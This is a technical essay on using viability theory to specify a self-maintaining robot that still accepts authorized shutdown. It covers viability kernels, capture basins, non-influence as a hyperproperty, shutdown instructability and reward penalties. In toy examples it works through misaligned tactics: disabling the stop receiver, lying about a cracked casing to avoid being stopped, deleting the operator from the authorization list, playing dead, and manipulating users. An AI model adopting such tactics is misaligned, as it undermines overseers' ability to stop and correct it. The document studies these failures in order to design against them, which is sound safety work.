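The small robot can change its action instantly, so it needs no early warning. If it is working at cell 3 with 7 units, it works for three more steps under the inertia principle, until it has 4 units and the regulation map no longer allows work. It then returns to the charger with 1 unit and has to charge. Charging never threatens viability, so it stays at the charger forever. This satisfies K, which requires the robot to have charge but not to work. Aubin calls the set of states that are viable under a constant control a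 "viability niche", and a heavy trajectory that enters one never leaves.

Now suppose the designer adds a second constraint, that the robot must never go more than nine steps in a row without working at cell 3. The trip to the charger takes three steps, charging takes three, and the return to cell 3 takes three, so the robot has to leave as soon as it finishes charging. The result is the familiar twelve-step circuit, now derived from two constraints and the inertia principle, with no reward, schedule or discount factor. In *Ockham's razor*, Aubin (2008) similarly derives cyclic behavior from viability and inertia constraints, without periodic equations.

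### The cost of computing a kernel

The algorithm gives an exact answer for the small robot because the robot has finitely many states. For a continuous system, Saint-Pierre's approach replaces time with short steps and the state space with a grid. The system's next state usually falls between grid points, so one version of the method draws a small box around it and treats every grid point in the box as a possible next state. Under suitable assumptions, the computed kernels converge to the true kernel as the time steps and grid spacing shrink.

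On any actual grid, though, the result can be wrong. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) points out that existing grid methods may classify unsafe states as safe. Its method divides the state space into cells and, for each cell, calculates a region that contains every point the system could reach from there in one step. It labels a cell safe only if control succeeds even when the system always lands in the worst part of that region, and unsafe only if control fails even when the system always lands in the best part. The program can then split the undecided cells into smaller ones and try again.

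In one of their tests, a car moves at constant speed and must steer around a circular obstacle without leaving a square. On a grid of 1,728,000 cells, before any splitting, the method proved about 56 percent of the cells safe and 27 percent unsafe, and left 17 percent undecided.

*Computing an Inner and an Outer Approximation of the Viability Kernel* (Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin, 2016) uses interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges of numbers instead of single values to keep rounding errors within known bounds. In its example, a car with limited acceleration has to stay on a hilly road between two cliffs. The program first finds small regions around the tops and bottoms of the hills that it can prove viable. It then divides the rest of K into boxes. If some control takes every state in a box into the proven region without leaving K, the box joins that region. If every control takes the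 box out of K or into states already ruled out, the program rules out the box too. It cuts the remaining boxes in half and tries again. The first stage took 10 seconds and the second took 1 hour and 23 minutes, for a system with only two variables, position and speed.

The computation required rises steeply with the number of variables. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the figures for a grid with 101 points per variable: 10,201 points for two variables, more than 100 million for four and more than a trillion for six. Storing a single number for each point of the six-variable grid would take several terabytes. A robot arm usually has at least two variables per joint, so an arm with three joints would usually need a grid at least that large.

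Tabbara and colleagues met this limit on the related problem of reaching a target safely. In three examples with two, three and four variables, their program classified between 88 and 98 percent of the state space in about 5 to 32 minutes. With five variables, it had classified only 11.5 percent when it ran out of memory on a computer with 18 gigabytes.

This is a particular problem for self-maintenance, because everything the agent has to maintain adds at least one variable. If the small robot also had to keep track of its motor temperature, wheel wear and lubricant, with ten levels for each, it would have 66,000 states instead of 66. With ten added variables instead of three, it would have 660 billion.

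Some methods reduce the amount of computation needed. *Towards safe and optimal flight* (2026) approximates the kernel for a multirotor drone by finding only its boundary. The approximation is conservative, so it should contain only survivable states, but the drone may have to leave it to survive. The small robot would have the same problem if an approximation left out the state with 2 units at cell 1. The other 44 states would still be survivable, but a robot at cell 2 with 3 units could get home only through the omitted state. The drone's controller can still use the approximation to provide safety guarantees.

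The method in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) starts with a nearly safe set of states and recalculates only some of them at a time. If the process converges and the environment does not change in the meantime, it is guaranteed to recover the viability kernel of the original set, as calculated on the grid.

### When the model is wrong

Even an exact kernel is only as reliable as the model used to compute it. Suppose a worn bearing makes each of the small robot's moves use 2 units of energy, but its regulation map was computed for moves that use 1. Starting at cell 3 with 4 units, the robot follows the map toward home and its battery is empty when it reaches cell 1.

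The inertia principle makes such errors more dangerous, because a heavy trajectory goes to the edge of the kernel before changing course. The small robot does this on every circuit, so even slightly underestimating the energy it needs for driving could strand it.

Errors in the form of a model can matter as much as errors in its numbers. Aubin gives the example of the logistic equation, x′ = rx(1 − x), a standard model of population growth. If x starts between 0 and 1, it stays there for any r of at least 0. But in a similar-looking discrete equation, where the next value of x is rx(1 − x), x can leave that interval when r is greater than 4. With r = 5, for example, 0.5 goes to 1.25. The viability kernel then shrinks from the whole interval to a Cantor set, which has infinitely many points but contains no interval. Aubin avoids this by deriving the discrete equation from the continuous one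 using small time steps, which keeps the whole interval viable.

Some systems can tolerate small errors in the model. *Invariance Theorems for Differential Inclusions* gives a result for a convex K with a nonempty interior. If, at the boundary of K, every velocity the system can take points strictly inward, and F satisfies a compactness condition, then the velocities of every sufficiently similar model also point strictly inward there. The continuous version of the robot has no such margin, because its only safe velocity runs along the edge of the kernel. If it uses even slightly more charge than expected, it crosses the edge.

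The designer can create a margin by requiring the charge to be at least twice the distance plus 1. A robot at this limit that drives home at full speed moves strictly inward at the expected consumption of 1 unit per cell, and at any other consumption below 2 units per cell. The stricter requirement leaves less time for work, as the discriminating kernel does.

### Survival without a score

In *Differential Inclusions and Viability Theory*, Aubin and Cellina (1982), the founders of viability theory, were interested in economic, social and biological systems that appear to have "neither aims nor targets nor desire to optimize some criterion". Such systems only have to stay within their constraints. Aubin and Cellina contrast this with optimal control theory, which selects the trajectories that do best by some criterion.

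The kernel is attractive for an agent that must accept shutdown because it sorts states into survivable and not survivable, and assigns no value to additional time in operation. A state from which the robot will fail in five steps and one from which it will fail in fifty are both outside the kernel. The kernel also doesn't rank the states inside it by charge. It has no equivalent of the extra reward that the robot could expect from disabling its receiver.

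The viability kernel contains only the states from which the robot can stay within the constraint set K forever. A switched-off robot is outside K, so if the model includes the stop button, the regulation map will exclude any action that lets the operator stop the robot, whenever the robot has an alternative that keeps it running.

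## Adding authorized shutdown to the viability kernel

Viability theory can allow for shutdown by adding a target set C of states inside K. The system then has to stay in K only until it reaches C.

### Targets and capture basins

Aubin defines two sets for a system with a target. The capture basin, Capt(K, C), contains the states from which at least one course of action reaches C in finite time without leaving K on the way. The viability kernel with a target, Viab(K, C), also contains the states from which the system can stay in K forever without reaching C. Aubin proves that

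Viab(K, C) = Viab(K \ C) ∪ Capt(K, C)

where K \ C is the part of K outside the target. In other words, the system can either keep going forever or finish. These are the right options for a robot that nobody has yet ordered to stop. A capture basin alone would require the robot to end up switched off even if the operator never wanted that.

If the target is to be at the charger with at least 1 unit of charge, the small robot's capture basin is the same 45 states as its viability kernel. Monnet and colleagues prove that when a target lies inside the kernel, its capture basin does too, because a system that reaches the target can keep surviving from there. A switched-off robot can't keep running, so making "off" a target can bring states outside the kernel into the capture basin.

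### Three ways to classify "off"

The small robot now has a new action. At cell 0, it can use 1 unit of charge to permanently disable the receiver for its stop signal. In each step, the robot acts first, and then the operator may press the stop button. If the receiver works, pressing the button cuts the power immediately. The state now has to include the robot's position and charge, whether the receiver works, and whether the robot is on.

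The calculation treats the operator as a disturbance who may press at any step or never. The robot needs a guarantee that holds in every case, so the relevant set is the discriminating kernel, with or without a target. The result depends on which "off" states the designer accepts:

| What counts as success | Running states kept, with a live receiver | Disabling the receiver | Robot pressing a button of its own |
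|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on | 9 | The only action allowed | Forbidden |
| Staying on, or being off for any reason | 45 (60 if the robot has its own button) | Allowed | Allowed |
| Staying on with a live receiver, or being off by an authorized order | 45 | Forbidden | Forbidden |

If being off counts as a failure, the operator can push the robot out of K at the end of any step while the receiver is live. To prevent this, the robot must disable the receiver immediately, which it can do only at cell 0 and only with at least 2 units of charge, since it needs 1 unit left afterwards. The kernel therefore contains only nine states with a live receiver, those at cell 0 with charges from 2 to 10. It also contains 45 states in which the receiver is already disabled. The reward for work produced the same behavior, but here it arises without any reward, because the designer required guaranteed survival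 and the operator can switch the robot off.

*Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (Liniger and Lygeros, 2017) distinguishes the discriminating kernel, where the controller knows the disturbance's current move before choosing its own, from the leadership kernel, where it does not. The small robot must choose its move without knowing whether a press is coming, as in the leadership kernel. If it could foresee each press, the same nine states would remain in the kernel, but the robot could wait at the charger with a live receiver and disable it only when a press was coming, so an operator would see nothing wrong until the button was needed.

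**Off as a target.** If every "off" state belongs to the target, a press is no longer a failure. All 45 states from the basic kernel return, and the robot can leave its receiver alone. But it may also disable the receiver in the same nine states as before, because a robot with a disabled receiver can still stay in K forever. Which it does depends on the rule for selecting among allowed actions. A robot that picks the allowed action with the highest expected reward for work would disable the receiver, as it did before.

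The guarantee must hold for every possible operator. If the calculation only required some combination of robot and operator behavior to work, it would keep 55 states with a live receiver. The ten extra states include cell 5 with 2 units, from which the robot can't get home but the operator could switch it off before its battery runs out. A robot following that map could strand itself and run out of battery if the operator never switched it off.

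If the robot has its own off button, which it can press in any cell without using charge, it can reach the target from any of the 60 states with at least 1 unit. The kernel then excludes only states with a flat battery. The robot may switch itself off in its first step, or work at cell 5 until it has 1 unit left and then switch itself off. Either way, it fails the maintenance requirement. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, describe a reward-based version of this problem from earlier work. If being shut down gives zero reward and everything else gives negative reward, an optimal agent seeks shutdown as soon as it can. They call such an agent fairly safe but not very useful.

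**Authorized off as a target.** The designer can remove both faults by redefining the target and K. The target now contains only the states in which the robot is off because of an authorized order. K contains only those states and the running states with a working receiver and some charge. Disabling the receiver or pressing its own button therefore takes the robot out of K. The kernel again has 45 running states, and the robot may move, work and charge exactly as the basic regulation map allowed.

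This version also prevents the robot from neglecting the receiver. Suppose the receiver corrodes unless the robot services it at the charger at least once every twenty steps. A robot that misses the deadline leaves K, so the regulation map makes it return to the charger before then, even though the service does nothing for its battery. The state must now include a counter of the steps since the last service.

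Within this model, the specification meets the maintenance requirement, and the hardware meets the stopping requirement. The kernel doesn't rank staying on above an authorized shutdown, because it counts both as success and gives neither a score. The non-influence requirement is harder to meet.

### A truthful report and a misleading one

Suppose the small robot's battery casing is cracked. At the charger, the robot can report either "casing cracked" or "casing sound" to the operator, and sending either report uses no charge. The operator will stop the robot if they learn of the crack.

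If the robot tells the truth, the operator presses the button and the robot reaches the target. If it lies, the operator doesn't press the button, and the robot is still running with a live receiver in one of the 45 states. Both reports lead to acceptable states, so the regulation map allows both. Thorstad's weaker version of the requirement, which lets an agent encourage its own shutdown, would not permit the lie, because the lie prevents a shutdown request.

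A designer can make this lie count as a failure by adding a variable for whether the last report was true and excluding from K any state where it was false. That seems well worth doing, but the robot could still mislead the operator with a true report, for example by mentioning the crack deep in a long log or sending the report when nobody is on duty. It could also get itself switched off by bumping into the operator. The designer would have to foresee each trick and define K to exclude it.

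There is a general reason why such a list can't capture non-influence itself. Consider three operators who might receive the report:

| Operator | Response to "cracked" | Response to "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| Always presses | Press | Press |
| Never presses | No press | No press |
| Presses only on news of a crack | Press | No press |

The choice of report makes a difference only with an operator who responds to it. But every run with that operator also occurs with another. An operator who always presses will press after "cracked", and one who never presses will not press after "sound". If a list of acceptable runs permits any report to an operator whose mind is already made up, it must include all four combinations of report and response. It therefore also permits the lie that stops a responsive operator from pressing. A constraint set has the same problem, since it tests each state of a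 run separately.

This argument is adapted from computer security and is not a published theorem of viability theory. Noninterference requires that secret inputs have no effect on what the public can observe. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain that whether one run is acceptable depends on which other runs the system has, so noninterference is a property of the whole set of runs. They call such a property a hyperproperty. *Hypercontracts* (2021) makes the same point with a system whose secret input, public input and output are each a single bit. In the robot's case, the report corresponds to the secret input and the operator's decision corresponds to the output.

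The designer could accept a stricter rule than non-influence, such as a ban on every false or missing report, even those that make no difference. K can express that rule, but the rule forbids some harmless behavior and still doesn't cover influence by true reports.

The regulation map's permissiveness is also a weakness. A controller that uses only some of the map's actions still keeps the system in the kernel, provided it uses at least one in each state. But narrowing the choice of actions can introduce influence that the full map doesn't have. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, but a narrower version that always outputs the secret reveals it completely. Similarly, a map that lets the robot send either report, whatever the state of its casing, contains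 no pattern of deception. A controller can add one by choosing "sound" whenever the truth would get the robot stopped.

### Enlarging the state

The designer can include anything in the state, even a complete memory of the past, but that memory would not show whether the robot's report prevented a press. It would let K refer to past lies, but it would record only the report that the robot sent and what the operator then did. After a report of "sound", an operator who never presses leaves the same record as one who presses only on news of a crack.

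A better reply is to add a second copy of the robot and its operator, starting in the same state as the first. In one copy the robot does what its controller chooses, and in the other it follows some standard behavior. The enlarged constraint set requires the two operators to make the same decision. This is an ordinary set of states for the pair, so the usual kernel algorithm applies. Clarkson and Schneider prove a general result of this kind for verification. If a pair of finite runs is always enough to expose a violation, checking the original system is equivalent to checking an ordinary safety property of two copies side by side.

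So viability theory can express non-influence after all, but the designer has to supply a good deal more.

First, somebody has to choose the twin's standard behavior. A truthful report of a crack counts as influence if the twin stays silent, because the report causes a press, but silence counts as influence if the twin reports truthfully. Comparing only the runs the robot's controller actually produces would not avoid this choice. A robot that always sends "sound" never sends "cracked", so its runs don't show what that report would have done.

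The designer also needs a model of the operator, which the calculation didn't need before because it allowed any pattern of presses. If the model lets the operators in the two copies act independently, one may press while the other doesn't, whatever the robots report, so no running state with a live receiver remains in the kernel. If the model forces them to act alike, the robot passes whatever it reports. A useful model must predict how this operator would respond to each report, but no one can check its prediction for a report the robot didn't send.

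The computation grows too. Even without the receiver, the small robot's 66 states become 4,356 pairs, which is still easy to compute. Liniger and Lygeros studied a more realistic problem, a miniature race car that has to stay on a track. With four variables and a grid of about 65.5 million points, the viability kernel took about 5 hours to compute and the discriminating kernel about 44. Adding a twin would square the number of points, to about 4.3 quadrillion.

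If the twin follows a fixed behavior, the problem is still of the usual kind. The problem changes when the requirement compares two runs of the same controller, such as a rule that the robot's reports must never depend on how much work it has waiting. The algorithm can then no longer judge each pair of states separately, because the controller must act on what the robot can know in its own run. Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner (2021), in *Controller Synthesis for Hyperproperties*, show that constructing a controller is still possible in principle when the system has finitely many states. But for requirements about every pair of runs, the problem is NP-complete in the number of states, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Requirements that mix "for every run" with "there is a run" can be harder still.

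The problem is harder when there is no fixed system to restrict. *Synthesizing Reactive Systems from Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2019) shows that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a program meeting such a specification exists, although the paper's prototype handled several examples involving secrecy and information flow. For a robot with a finite model, computation is probably a smaller obstacle than modeling the operator.

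### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, start from the comparison between what happened and what would have happened. In their causal model, the agent makes a first decision, which may influence the human. The human then requests shutdown or doesn't, the agent makes a second decision, and it shuts down or carries on. Their running example is a chatbot trained to maximize the time a person spends talking to it. It could shape the conversation so that the person never asks it to stop, or open a new chat window if the person does ask.

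They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions. Below, H = 0 means the human requests shutdown, S = 0 means the agent and any helpers it has created are shut down, and U is the human's utility.

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The expression do(H = 0) means that someone sets the request by hand, whatever the human would otherwise have done.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what the human knows, the expected utility of letting the agent proceed is lower than that of shutting it down. The agent has to ensure that this is so.
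- Caution: the expected utility of shutting the agent down is at least 0, which stands for a neutral outcome.

Obedience includes how an agent would respond to orders that are never given. Suppose a robot disables its receiver and persuades the operator never to press the off button. It never disobeys an actual order, but it isn't obedient, because it wouldn't stop if someone pressed the button. A robot that follows the authorized-off specification is obedient. Caution prevents an agent from making itself indispensable, for example by ensuring that switching it off would do serious damage.

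Vigilance is the condition that bears on the two reports. Suppose running the robot is worth 2 to the operator if the casing is sound and −10 if it is cracked, and shutting it down is worth 0. If 30 percent of casings are cracked and the robot always reports "sound", the report carries no information. Running the robot is then worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.6 on average, so a vigilant operator would press every time. If the operator trusts the report and doesn't press, the robot fails the vigilance condition, although the kernel calculation gave no grounds for rejecting it.

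But if only 10 percent of casings are cracked, letting the robot run is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8. The operator can leave it running and still count as vigilant, so a robot that always reports "sound" meets all three conditions. A truthful robot would be worth 1.8, because the operator would stop it whenever the casing was cracked. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown through threats, deception or withheld information. That seems too strong, because they define vigilance by what the operator knows. With these values, a robot that always reports "sound" meets the conditions whenever fewer than one casing in six is cracked.

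They acknowledge that other manipulation remains possible, as long as the agent does enough good to make up for it. For example, an agent might cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power. Their definition covers only behavior and its consequences, while the original idea of corrigibility also covered what the agent is trying to do. They think this makes their definition easier to test, since nobody has to look inside the agent. Whether an agent meets the definition also depends on the particular human involved, so the same robot could pass with an attentive operator and fail with a careless one.

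Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable agent has an expected utility of at least 0 for the human. Obedience alone would not guarantee this. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that being responsive to human intervention and being beneficial are logically independent, since a responsive agent can do harm and an unresponsive one can do good. Carey and Everitt's guarantee therefore also depends on vigilance and caution, which are assumptions about when the human will intervene and how much harm the intervention will do.

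An agent might also shut down when it should without relying on orders, which Carey and Everitt call shutdown alignment. In their example, a chatbot manipulates a person into giving the wrong instruction, works out what the person really wants and does the opposite of what it was told. It shuts down whenever it should, but if the person changes and now wants to be obeyed, the chatbot does worse than if it had shut down. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance are together necessary and sufficient for an agent to do at least as well as shutting down under every change in the human's values and behavior that preserves vigilance.

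Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that maximizes a task reward with the three conditions as constraints. It is sound if some policy meets the conditions, but checking vigilance and caution requires knowing the human's true utility function, including values such as the −10 for running with a cracked casing. They point out that a designer who knew this function could build an agent to maximize it directly and would have much less need for instructions. They suggest approximations, including having other AI systems debate a plan's merits and penalizing effects that are large or hard to reverse. It is an open question whether any of these could come close enough to ensuring vigilance.

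### Recording who gave the order

The authorized-off specification assumes that the state records who stopped the robot. Authorization is much easier to record than influence. Clarkson and Schneider treat access control, the rule that each operation must be within the requester's rights, as a property of single runs. An unauthorized operation is visible in the run where it happens, without asking what would have happened otherwise. The designer can therefore add to the state a list of the people entitled to stop the robot and the identity of whoever pressed the button.

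Clarkson and Schneider's definition uses the rights in force just before the operation. This stops a requester from acquiring a right in the act of using it, but not from changing the list a step earlier. A robot that could edit the list might delete the operator, and the operator's press would then no longer be an authorized order. K must therefore require that the operator stays on the list, just as it requires a live receiver.

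Forgery is harder to handle. Suppose a thief has copied the code that the operator's remote sends. The robot receives the same signal from both remotes, so it can't stop for one and carry on for the other. If the designer counts a forged stop as a failure, every running state with a live receiver is one signal away from failure. The robot isn't allowed to disable the receiver, so no running state remains in the kernel. If the designer then drops the requirement for a live receiver, the original fault returns, and the calculation again gives the nine states in which the robot has to disable the receiver at once.

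This robot's target should include every stop that carries a valid code. All 45 states then return, but a thief who has the code can stop the robot. The operator would lose some work but could restart the robot. If the robot judged for itself whether an order with a valid code was genuine, it might reject a real order, which seems worse. The better choice could differ for a machine whose sudden halt injures people. Digital signatures would make forgery harder, although a stolen key would still produce valid orders.

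The robot must also be unable to produce a valid code. If it can record a shutdown order and replay it later, it can switch itself off, just as it could with its own off button, and the kernel grows to 60 states. A single-use code would prevent this, provided the robot can't intercept a new one before it takes effect.

### Machines that cannot stop at once

Cutting the power is not always a safe way to stop a system. Carey and Everitt note that an immediate switch-off could be dangerous if the system runs an electricity network, and ineffective if it has passed its work to other agents. Ideally, they say, a shutdown ends the system's influence on the world and returns control to the user responsibly. Thorstad also makes the duty to shut down depend on circumstances, since different behavior may be desirable in different cases. In a viability model, the designer can account for these differences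 by choosing which "off" states belong to the target. For example, the target might exclude states in which a robot is off but blocking a fire door, or off while its helpers are still running.

Once the operator has given an order, the kernel with a target is no longer suitable because it lets the system stay in K forever without reaching the target. A capture basin alone is also too weak. Suppose the small robot has to return to the charger before it switches off. If the rule only keeps it in the capture basin, it could keep working and recharging indefinitely, always able to return and switch off but never doing so. It needs a deadline, which the designer can enforce by adding a countdown to the state.

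The calculation works backwards from the stopping place. With no steps left, the robot must be at the charger with at least 1 unit, which gives 10 states. With one step left, it can also be at cell 1 with at least 2 units, which brings the total to 19 states. The totals for two, three, four and five steps are 27, 34, 40 and 45.

With a three-step deadline, the robot can safely receive a shutdown order in 34 of the 45 survivable states. The operator may give the order at any time, so the deadline restricts the robot even before an order arrives, and it must never enter cell 4 or 5. It can still work at cell 3, but it has to leave as soon as an order arrives. If it is at cell 1 with enough charge when the order arrives, it can finish up to two steps of work first. With a two-step deadline, it could not work at cell 3 at all.

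While stopping, the robot has to survive only until the deadline. Tabbara and colleagues' problem of reaching a target safely has this form, and *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* (2013) defines a discriminating kernel in which the system must stay in K only up to a fixed time. Suppose the safe stopping place is a bay at cell 5 instead of the charger. A robot that receives an order at cell 4 with 5 units should drive to the bay and arrive with 4, even though it could not get back to the charger from there. The ordinary regulation map would exclude this move, so the robot needs a different map after it receives the order.

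The target must also be a state that the robot can't leave. Gunter and colleagues model shutdown as a set of inescapable "safe states", and the designer can add conditions such as a time limit or the absence of remote helpers. They warn about agents that "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but lets them restart. A robot whose motors and lights are off, but whose controller is still running on a timer, could be an example.

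Gunter and colleagues prove that policies that don't play dead can still shut down promptly despite small errors in the model. Suppose every policy within some margin of optimal reaches a safe state in fewer than N steps on average. Then, in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within half that margin that doesn't play dead reaches one in fewer than N + 1 steps on average. However, their definition doesn't require the agent to stop on request. They note that an agent could meet it while temporarily resisting shutdown or improperly influencing the decision to shut it down.

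## When a bounded objective brings back the value of survival

The regulation map usually leaves a controller several actions to choose from. Under Aubin's inertia principle, the controller changes its action as little as possible, but a designer who wants deliveries will more often have it choose by reward. The robot could maximize its reward using only actions in the map. If nobody has computed the map, the usual substitute in reinforcement learning is a penalty. The robot may then take any action, but it loses a lot of reward if it enters a forbidden state.

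### From a constraint to a penalty

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) work out in *Safe Value Functions* when this substitute is exact. A penalty p reduces a run's return by γᵗp if the run first fails at step t, and by nothing if it never fails. They prove that, under certain conditions, there is a finite threshold p\* above which every optimal policy for the penalized problem stays in the viability kernel and does as well as any policy that stays there.

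The proof compares the values of states inside and outside the kernel. If the robot always fails within T steps from any state outside the kernel, the discounted penalty is at least γᵀp, so a large enough p makes every state outside worth less than every state inside. The robot therefore never gets a higher return by leaving the kernel, whatever reward it could collect before failing.

In the earlier example, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for each step of work at cell 3, the robot's best policy was to run its battery flat. The critical choice comes at cell 3 with 4 units left. Working until the battery is flat earns about 3.44, while going back to charge and then repeating the circuit is worth about 1.46. Failure comes after four steps, so the penalty for it is discounted by 0.9⁴ and must exceed (3.44 − 1.46)/0.9⁴, or about 3.0, to make charging the better choice. With any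 larger penalty, the robot stays in the kernel from all 45 states.

Massiani and colleagues also give a general formula for a sufficient penalty in discrete time:

p\* = [R_U(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min]/γᵀ

For the small robot, R_U, the highest reward outside the kernel, is 1, and T, the longest time to failure from there, is 5 steps. R_in, the lowest reward for an action that keeps the robot in the kernel, is 0, and R_out, the highest reward for any other action, is 1. V_min, the value of the worst state in the kernel for a robot that respects the constraint, is about 1.2. The formula gives 7.8, which is safe but more than twice what this robot needs.

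Because the formula divides by γᵀ, a short-sighted agent that fails slowly may need a very large penalty. Massiani and colleagues calculate the required penalty under several reward functions for a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with a discount factor of 0.6. A reward of 1 for being near the right altitude, whatever the satellite's speed, requires a penalty of 111. A reward function that subtracts reward for high speed and for thrust requires a penalty of 136. With no task reward, any positive penalty is enough.

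The result has three main conditions: the system is deterministic, the time to failure outside the kernel has an upper limit, and the designer wants no failures. A penalty can't reliably express a small tolerated risk. In one example, a safe action earns nothing, a risky one earns a reward and then fails, and the designer allows the risky action with a probability of 0.1. The best policy always takes the risky action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability of taking it is equally good.

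Like the penalty for disabling the receiver, this penalty has to grow with the reward for work. At a reward of 2 per step, the threshold doubles to about 6. The regulation map stays the same whatever the reward.

### Learning a kernel from data

Even with a suitable penalty, an agent that learns by trial and error may fail many times before it learns to avoid failure. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, train a safety filter alongside the controller. The filter approximates a relaxed viability kernel, in which the system only has to stay safe for a limited number of steps, and only with high probability.

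The method starts with recorded data and a definition of failure, and uses the data to train several models of how the system moves. Where the models disagree, the method treats their predictions as unreliable. It then trains the filter in simulation to avoid both failures and regions where predictions are unreliable. When the controller proposes an action the filter rules out, the filter substitutes the nearest permitted one. The controller collects new data under this supervision, the models improve, and the next filter can permit more actions.

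Eisele and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, running each ten times. In one, a cart had to reach a goal while balancing a pole. The other used a two-legged walker with 17 state variables, for which a grid with 101 points per variable would need about 10³⁴ points. The method had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than the comparison methods, and at most one per run on the cart task. It controlled the systems at least as well as the other safe methods, though a method with no safety mechanism scored higher. On the walker, its performance stopped improving, which Eisele and colleagues link to the difficulty of expanding the reliable region with so many variables.

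The exact kernel assigns no score for surviving longer, but this filter's training rewards it. The filter receives a reward of 1 for each step the system stays in the safe and reliable set, and −1/(1 − γ) when the system leaves it, which ends the run. If γ is 0.95, a state from which the system fails after 5 steps has a value of about −11, and one from which it fails after 50 steps has a value of about 17.

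No operator could stop the system in these experiments. Suppose a designer used the same scoring for the small robot and counted a stopped robot as having left the safe set. If the operator had a 0.1 chance of pressing the button at each step, leaving the receiver alone would have a value of −6.2 and disabling it would have a value of 20. The filter would learn to push the robot toward disabling its receiver, even though nobody had given the robot a task.

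Entropy regularization, a common addition to reinforcement learning that rewards an agent for keeping its actions random, has a similar side effect. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) find that it makes a constrained agent avoid states where few actions are safe, so the agent copes better when something disturbs its actions. With this bonus, no finite penalty reproduces the constrained solution exactly, but above a finite threshold the policy's most likely actions are the right ones. They note that ending the bonus at failure acts as a further penalty. Ending it at shutdown would do the same, because a stopped robot has no choices left to randomize. The small robot can choose among at most three actions in normal operation, so the bonus is at most ln 3, or about 1.1 per step before any weighting. At a discount factor of 0.95, running forever could be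 worth up to 22 even without a task.

### What being off is worth

In all these cases, the designer has assigned one value to running and, often by default, a different value to being off. The following table isolates the effect of this difference, assuming that the small robot can always stay within its charge band, the discount factor is 0.95, the chance of a press is 0.1 per step, and disabling the receiver carries no extra penalty.

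| Score per step, running | Score per step, off | Leave the receiver alone | Disable it | Be off now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6.9 | 20 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0 | −0.7 | −2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 19.3 | 18 | 20 |

In the first row, survival is valuable enough that the robot would give up as much as 13.1 to disable its receiver, even though the band is a modest goal. In the second row, it has no preference. The third row adds a small penalty for upkeep, which is enough to make being off the best outcome. In the last row, the designer tries to be fair by scoring a stopped robot as though it were perfectly maintained, but upkeep still makes running slightly worse.

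The robot can also prefer to be off if its only penalty is for leaving the band. Suppose the band is 4 to 10 units, each step below 4 carries a penalty of 1, and the robot has to keep repeating its twelve-step circuit. On the way home its charge falls to 3, 2 and 1. If the robot starts with a full battery, repeating the circuit forever is worth about −4.3. If being off carries no penalty, the robot does better by switching itself off or by provoking the operator into doing it.

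No single score for being off can make the robot indifferent to shutdown in every state. With the reward for work and the discount factor of 0.9 used above, following the regulation map gives an expected discounted reward of 2.8 at the charger with a full battery and 1.5 at cell 3 with 4 units. If being off scores 2, pressing the button lowers the robot's expected total in the first state and raises it in the second. Utility indifference, a corrigibility proposal discussed later, uses a score that varies with the state.

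Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a general version of the result about signs. They study AIXI, an idealized, uncomputable agent that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its next observation can sum to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it is about to die, meaning that it will observe and do nothing more. They prove that, for an agent maximizing expected reward, dying is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of 0.

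A version of the agent that knows its environment will not choose certain death if rewards are never negative and some action leads to a positive expected return. If all rewards are negative, it will choose certain death whenever an action leads to it. Moving the rewards for staying alive from the range 0 to 1 down to the range −1 to 0 therefore turns death from the worst outcome into the best. Such a shift would normally leave an agent's choices unchanged, but here the reward for death stays at 0.

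The small robot behaves the same way. If a designer subtracts 2 from every reward while it runs, work earns −1 and disabling the receiver earns −2. The robot still prefers work to idleness by the same margin. But leaving the receiver alone is now worth −6.9 and disabling it is worth −21, so the robot now favors the press it used to prevent. A designer who shifted the rewards for an unrelated reason, such as encouraging faster deliveries, could accidentally reverse the robot's preference about shutdown.

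The zero is only a default. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) considers how an AIXI robot might behave in society and suggests basing part of its reward on its battery level and physical condition. On this account, whether the robot would kill itself probably depends on whether its upbringing taught it to expect maximal or minimal reward forever after its death.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety measure, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable of doing so. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent poses risks of its own. For the small robot, negative rewards would also defeat the maintenance requirement, since running out of charge would end them just as the stop button would.

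They also find that agents that estimate risks from their own experience can underestimate them. Each time AIXI survives a dangerous step, it becomes more confident that its environment is safe, because the only observation that could correct it is its own death, which it cannot learn from. A robot that judged its battery reserve only from trips it had completed would make the same mistake. Engineers can avoid this by giving the robot records of other robots' failures.

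### Capped payoffs and satisficing

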